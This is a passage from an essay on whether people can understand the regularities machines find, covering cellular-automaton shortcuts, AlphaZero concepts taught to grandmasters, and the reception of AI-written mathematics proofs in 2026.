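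Even the number of variables found depends partly on the method. When Zhang and colleagues reran Chen's procedure, it gave 3.5 before rounding for the double pendulum and 4.5, which would round to four, for an elastic pendulum that needs six variables. Their own method gave 4.0 and 6.0. For the flame, where nobody knows the right number, Chen's procedure gave 10.4 and theirs gave 8.0.

### Proteins and the weather

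Physicists already had good variables for pendulums, but nobody had a practical way to work out from basic physics how a protein folds. Neural networks now predict many protein shapes well. Wolfram thinks they do so largely by matching pieces of a protein to pieces in their training data and joining them in plausible ways. He also thinks they have probably found pockets of reducibility that people didn't know about. If a few of those pockets recurred often, they would be new scientific results, such as a common structural motif beyond the familiar helices and sheets.

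He compared some predictions with experimental results. They agreed quite well for proteins whose structure looks simple to people, and often much less well for those that look complicated. This resembles what happened with his automaton and might suggest that the network's pockets are mostly the human ones, although he adds that people decide what counts as a good prediction. Biologists want the right overall shape and the right recognisable parts, not the exact position of every atom. A network that satisfies them has captured the aspects people care about, but we can infer little from this about the regularities it used. Weather forecasts raise the same difficulty. A network might do well by learning typical weather patterns and fitting them together, if the aspect of the weather people want to know about happens to be predictable that way.

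Comparing predicted and measured shapes therefore can't show which regularities a protein network uses. Researchers have to find out which protein features the network's internal variables respond to, and see how many of these features appear in biologists' catalogues. A high share of matches might only reflect a large catalogue, a loose standard for matching, or people's choices about which proteins to study and record. An unmatched variable might reflect noise, a familiar feature split between several variables, or a real regularity without a name. To tell these apart, researchers could test whether the variable predicts something measurable in proteins the network has never seen, and whether known features already predict it equally well.

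## Whether people can understand the regularities a machine uses

Suppose biologists find that a protein network uses a regularity nobody knew about. The last step of the argument for convergence is that people can understand it. Wolfram writes that reducibility lets us "develop understanding that we can capture in our minds", which is true of the pockets science has used so far. But a pocket only has to take less computation than running the system, so using one can still take far more computation than a person can manage.

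### Three costs of a regularity

Somebody first has to find a coarse-graining's projection and its coarse rule. Anyone who wants to use the coarse-graining then has to evaluate the projection on the case at hand and run the rule as far ahead as the prediction requires. A machine may be able to do the computation for any of these three steps when a person can't.

Finding a coarse-graining can take a lot of dull work. Trying every projection of three-cell blocks onto two colours means comparing 254 projections with the results of 512 starting rows, or 130,048 checks. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, while a person who took five seconds over each check would need about 180 hours. But in one coarse-graining of rule 146, a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black, and a person who is told this can start using it at once.

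Similarly, a person could watch rule 90 run from a random row for years without suspecting a shortcut, yet the shortcut can be taught in one sentence: after n steps, where n is a power of two, a cell is black if exactly one of the two starting cells n places to its left and right was black. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so the color of a cell in row 1,000,000 depends on 128 starting cells, and the cell is black if an odd number of them are black. Someone with a pencil could identify those cells and count the black ones in an hour or two.

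The same sentence is much less useful for row 1,048,575, whose number is the sum of twenty different powers of two. A cell there depends on 1,048,576 starting cells, and reading them at one per second would take twelve days. People can understand a regularity completely and still find that it takes too long to use in some cases.

Other regularities are hard for people to understand because the coarse rule is so large. Rule 146 also has a coarse-graining with 62 colours, whose rule needs an entry for every combination of three neighbouring colours, or 238,328 entries. A computer can store them in about a quarter of a megabyte, but printed at 500 entries to a page, they would fill nearly 480 pages. A person could look up each step but would learn little from doing so.

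### A projection that takes a billion operations

A network might label a forest A, B or C from a satellite image. If a forest labelled A is always B a year later, a forest labelled B is always C a year later, and C stays C, anyone can learn this coarse rule in a minute. They can then use the network's label to predict that a forest labelled A will be C in two years. But they couldn't feasibly compute the label themselves, because the network performs a billion multiplications and additions to produce it. At one per second, without sleep, that would take a person about 32 years.

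They also don't know what A means. If the network is given a kind of forest that wasn't in its training data, they can't tell from what they have learned whether to trust the label.

The billion operations don't prevent them from understanding it, though. Counting the black cells in a row of a billion cells takes a billion steps, and everybody understands the result. A thermometer in effect averages the motions of the molecules in a room so that people don't have to, but they still know what it measures, can compare it with a second thermometer, and can tell that it will read too high in direct sunlight. The number of black cells and the temperature both have short descriptions, however long the computation takes, but a network with 500 million weights might have no description much shorter than the list of its weights.

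This matches the difference between a program's running time and its length, which the definition of epiplexity keeps separate. A tool can carry out a long computation for a person, but no tool can shorten a description that is already as short as possible. Researchers usually don't know whether a shorter description exists. Whether one does may depend on how they trained the network, since small formulas captured the variables the machine chose for the double pendulum only after training had favoured smooth ones.

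### Too many concepts, or too deep

Even if each concept has a short description, there may be too many for a person to learn. Wolfram compares the 30,000 or so common words of a human language with the "emergent concepts" (clusters of internal activity) in today's neural networks. There can easily be millions of these. At twenty a day, a person would need about four years to learn 30,000 concepts and 137 years to learn a million.

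He also asks whether these clusters are useful abstractions or only "incidental examples of compression" used at one place in one network. If many of them are incidental, people lose little by not learning them. No one person has to learn all the rest, either. Specialists already have technical vocabularies, which Wolfram says make some things quicker to express but require longer training and are less flexible. One person can't understand everything a network does because it uses too many concepts, but that doesn't make any particular concept incomprehensible.

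Specialists are at a disadvantage when a regularity connects distant fields. Wolfram gives the example of applying an idea from relativity to biological evolution. He thinks larger brains or AIs could make such connections in a way that humans fundamentally can't, because no human brain can hold enough of what people now know. This limit mainly makes the connection harder to find. Once a machine has found it, a physicist and a biologist could probably explain it to each other.

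Depth is a harder problem. Wolfram puts human working memory at perhaps five or seven "chunks" of data. Suppose a prediction depends on twelve features, each of which is present or absent. Whether that is too many for a person depends on how they combine:

- If each feature adds something to a total, a person can consider the three or four largest effects and be roughly right.
- If the answer is yes whenever an odd number of features is present, a person can go through them one at a time, remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even.
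- If every combination has its own unrelated answer, there are 4,096 answers to learn and no way to break the task into smaller steps.

Wolfram expects that a larger mind could at least give us a rough, "explain like I'm 5" account of its thinking. He also compares us to a dog that listens to a conversation about philosophy and catches an occasional "sit" or "fetch". The quality of a rough account depends on the regularity. A rough account would work well for the features that add up to a total. It would be useless for the odd-or-even rule, because a person who knew eleven of the twelve features could still only guess if the twelfth was as likely to be present as absent. Yet the exact rule can be stated in one sentence, so a regularity with no good approximation can still be easy to explain in full.

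A rough account might also be a plausible story that has little to do with what the machine computes. People can test for this by using the account to predict the machine's answers in new cases and counting how many of the predictions are right.

Some concepts make sense only to someone who already understands others. For example, the programming language Wolfram designed has a function that applies any operation repeatedly. He reports that people, himself included, typically spend months or years with specific cases before they can use such a general construct, and that they can normally move up only one level of abstraction at a time. He suspects that combinators are "in some sense fundamentally beyond all brain-like systems", because they involve so much computation with nothing familiar to anchor it. If so, a network that works much like a brain couldn't think in combinators either, so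 they wouldn't prevent people from understanding that network.

Wolfram also makes a less pessimistic observation. In his experience, most higher abstractions don't feel "structurally different" once one understands them, and the same patterns of reasoning apply to different things. He can report only on abstractions he came to understand, so we can't infer from his experience how many others there are. It does suggest that an abstraction can look impenetrable before one understands it and turn out to be ordinary. He names one exception, the discovery that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, which shocked his intuition. Even that is now easy to teach, since anyone can work out the first few rows of rule 30 by hand.

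### What tools and notation can change

Some tools make regularities easier to find. Wolfram shows a cloud of points that looks random until he turns it to the right angle. A person can then see the regularities easily, even if a computer has to search for the angle. He also had a computer go through possible axiom systems for logic one after another. It found a single axiom with six operations, when the simplest system known before had nine. He says he could never have constructed the axiom himself, but anyone who knows the notation can read it in a few seconds.

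Notation can also make a regularity easier to use. Few people can multiply 487 by 936 in their heads, but most schoolchildren can do it on paper, because decimal notation lets them work on one column at a time and keep the rest written down. Notation helps in this way only when the calculation breaks into small steps. Wolfram notes that people can handle expressions built like sentences, with phrases nested inside phrases. They struggle with expressions that form a network with loops, because they have to follow several paths at once.

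Wolfram says that over the four decades he has spent developing his language, quite a few ideas that at first seemed abstruse have become more familiar, and learning them now "just takes education". People who grow up with a concept may therefore be able to understand it even if today's experts can't.

AI can serve as such a tool. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics to him. When one of them produces a promising argument, he has two or three others look for mistakes and then reads it critically himself, which limits how fast he can go. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The blogger adds that as long as doing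 mathematics includes understanding it, there is a limit to how fast anyone can do it, however good AI becomes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a direct test. The program AlphaZero taught itself without human games, yet McGrath and colleagues could read many human chess concepts from its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

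The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For each chess position, one layer of the network produces 16,384 numbers. A concept assigns a weight to each number, with most weights set to zero, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for weights that gave the preferred line the higher sum at every move (or always the lower sum, if the plan was to avoid something). They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61%, so the concepts were likely to be ones AlphaZero had learned late.

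The researchers then tested whether the concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

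This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further test eliminated 27.1% of the rest, because directions typical of human games could describe them about as well as directions typical of AlphaZero's games. The two steps together left 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

The four grandmasters rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all are current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept each puzzle belonged to.

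| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If we treat the 13 concepts as separate observations, and scores can change only by whole puzzles, this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

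It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. With the AI students, the researchers could separate this effect from learning specific concepts by training some students on random positions. They had no such comparison for people. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have provided one, but few players at world-champion level are available to recruit.

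One of the puzzles illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which later lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. One grandmaster called a move in another puzzle for this concept useful but "not natural". After training on the concept, that player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

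This fits Wolfram's remark that higher abstractions are rarely different in structure. But neither the grandmasters nor the researchers could say exactly what the concept was. Schut and colleagues describe it as exploiting weaknesses and improving the position of pieces, though they concede that this may not capture everything. People may have learned to use part of the projection from examples, as they learn to recognise a face, without being able to describe it.

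The results show that the best human players can learn some regularities a machine found without human data, after studying 12 to 16 examples. They don't show that people could learn eight in 13 of all AlphaZero's concepts, because the grandmasters saw only those that an earlier version of the same network could learn from a few examples. The 97.6% of candidates that failed this selection aren't necessarily incomprehensible. A candidate could fail because it fitted only one position, or because every earlier version had already learned too much of it. The researchers also considered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and they set aside whatever part of AlphaZero's strength comes from computing power alone.

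### Proofs that people can check but not follow

In mathematics, a machine's result can be useful even if nobody understands how the machine reached it. A theorem includes the exact conditions under which it applies, whereas a grandmaster who doesn't understand a chess move can't be sure when to repeat it. If the theorem's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can check every step, so people can rely on the theorem without following the proof. It is still an open question whether the AI-produced proofs of 2026 also contain ideas that mathematicians can use.

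The largest body of evidence appeared on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed a month to understand each manuscript, understanding them all would take 60 years.

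Many readers had trouble with the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* mentions explanations and formulas that make no sense, and results that others had already proved. Some proofs were also wrong. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

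These complaints are better evidence about the model's writing than about its concepts. The clarity of a paper doesn't show whether its ideas are familiar or would take years to absorb. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, so readers mostly have to reconstruct the ideas from the finished text. People edited the paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If mathematicians find that paper much easier to follow than the unedited ones, poor writing was probably a large part of the problem.

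One of OpenAI's October proofs has already spared Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, some technical difficulties, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. The proof concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Kim doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof, and nobody has finished verifying it. He can reuse the result, but not the reasoning behind it. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy is happier in Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), another summary of the same report. AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and he says that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

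Some evidence suggests that the machines use human concepts. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College London, regards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced in November as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. (The summary in 72news.ru reports that researchers have verified the proof, while the one in Vedomosti describes the assessment as unfinished.) If Caraiani is right, an expert who knows those structures should be able to follow each part of the proof, and its length would be the main obstacle. But these models learned from human papers, so their use of human structures is weak evidence about what a machine trained differently would do.

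It is much less clear that the proofs have given mathematicians new ideas to reuse. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, claims that the company's work "has already inspired further developments". None of the accounts of the October release describes a mathematician using a new method from one of the proofs to solve a different problem. Tom's Hardware reports the worry that the field may be unable to build on the results at all. Seven or eight weeks is a short time in mathematics, though, and a useful method might easily go unnoticed for that long.

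Checking a proof by computer doesn't help people understand it, and sometimes the proof that was checked isn't the one people are reading. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came with a written paper and a computer-checked version in Lean. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who work through the paper may therefore be learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

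In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that research on how programmers understand software will carry over to mathematics, since a Lean proof is in effect a program. His doctoral work included analysing what programmers said aloud as they maintained programs. The comparison is apt because companies often depend on working software that nobody on the staff can explain, and the difficulty becomes obvious when someone has to change it. Mathematicians are in the same position with a proof they can check but not understand. They can use the theorem as it stands, but they have to ask the machine again if they need a slightly different one.

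Fields medallists made a related point in an open letter in September, which Vedomosti summarises as saying that ideas conceived by AI won't fully come alive unless trained mathematicians develop them and integrate them into the rest of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues for preserving the human ability to understand mathematics, not for keeping problems unsolved. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding major AI results, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI's future publications should contain better explanations. If experts with good explanations and enough time still can't use the methods on their own problems, that will be much stronger evidence that some concepts are beyond human understanding than the confusion of the first few weeks.
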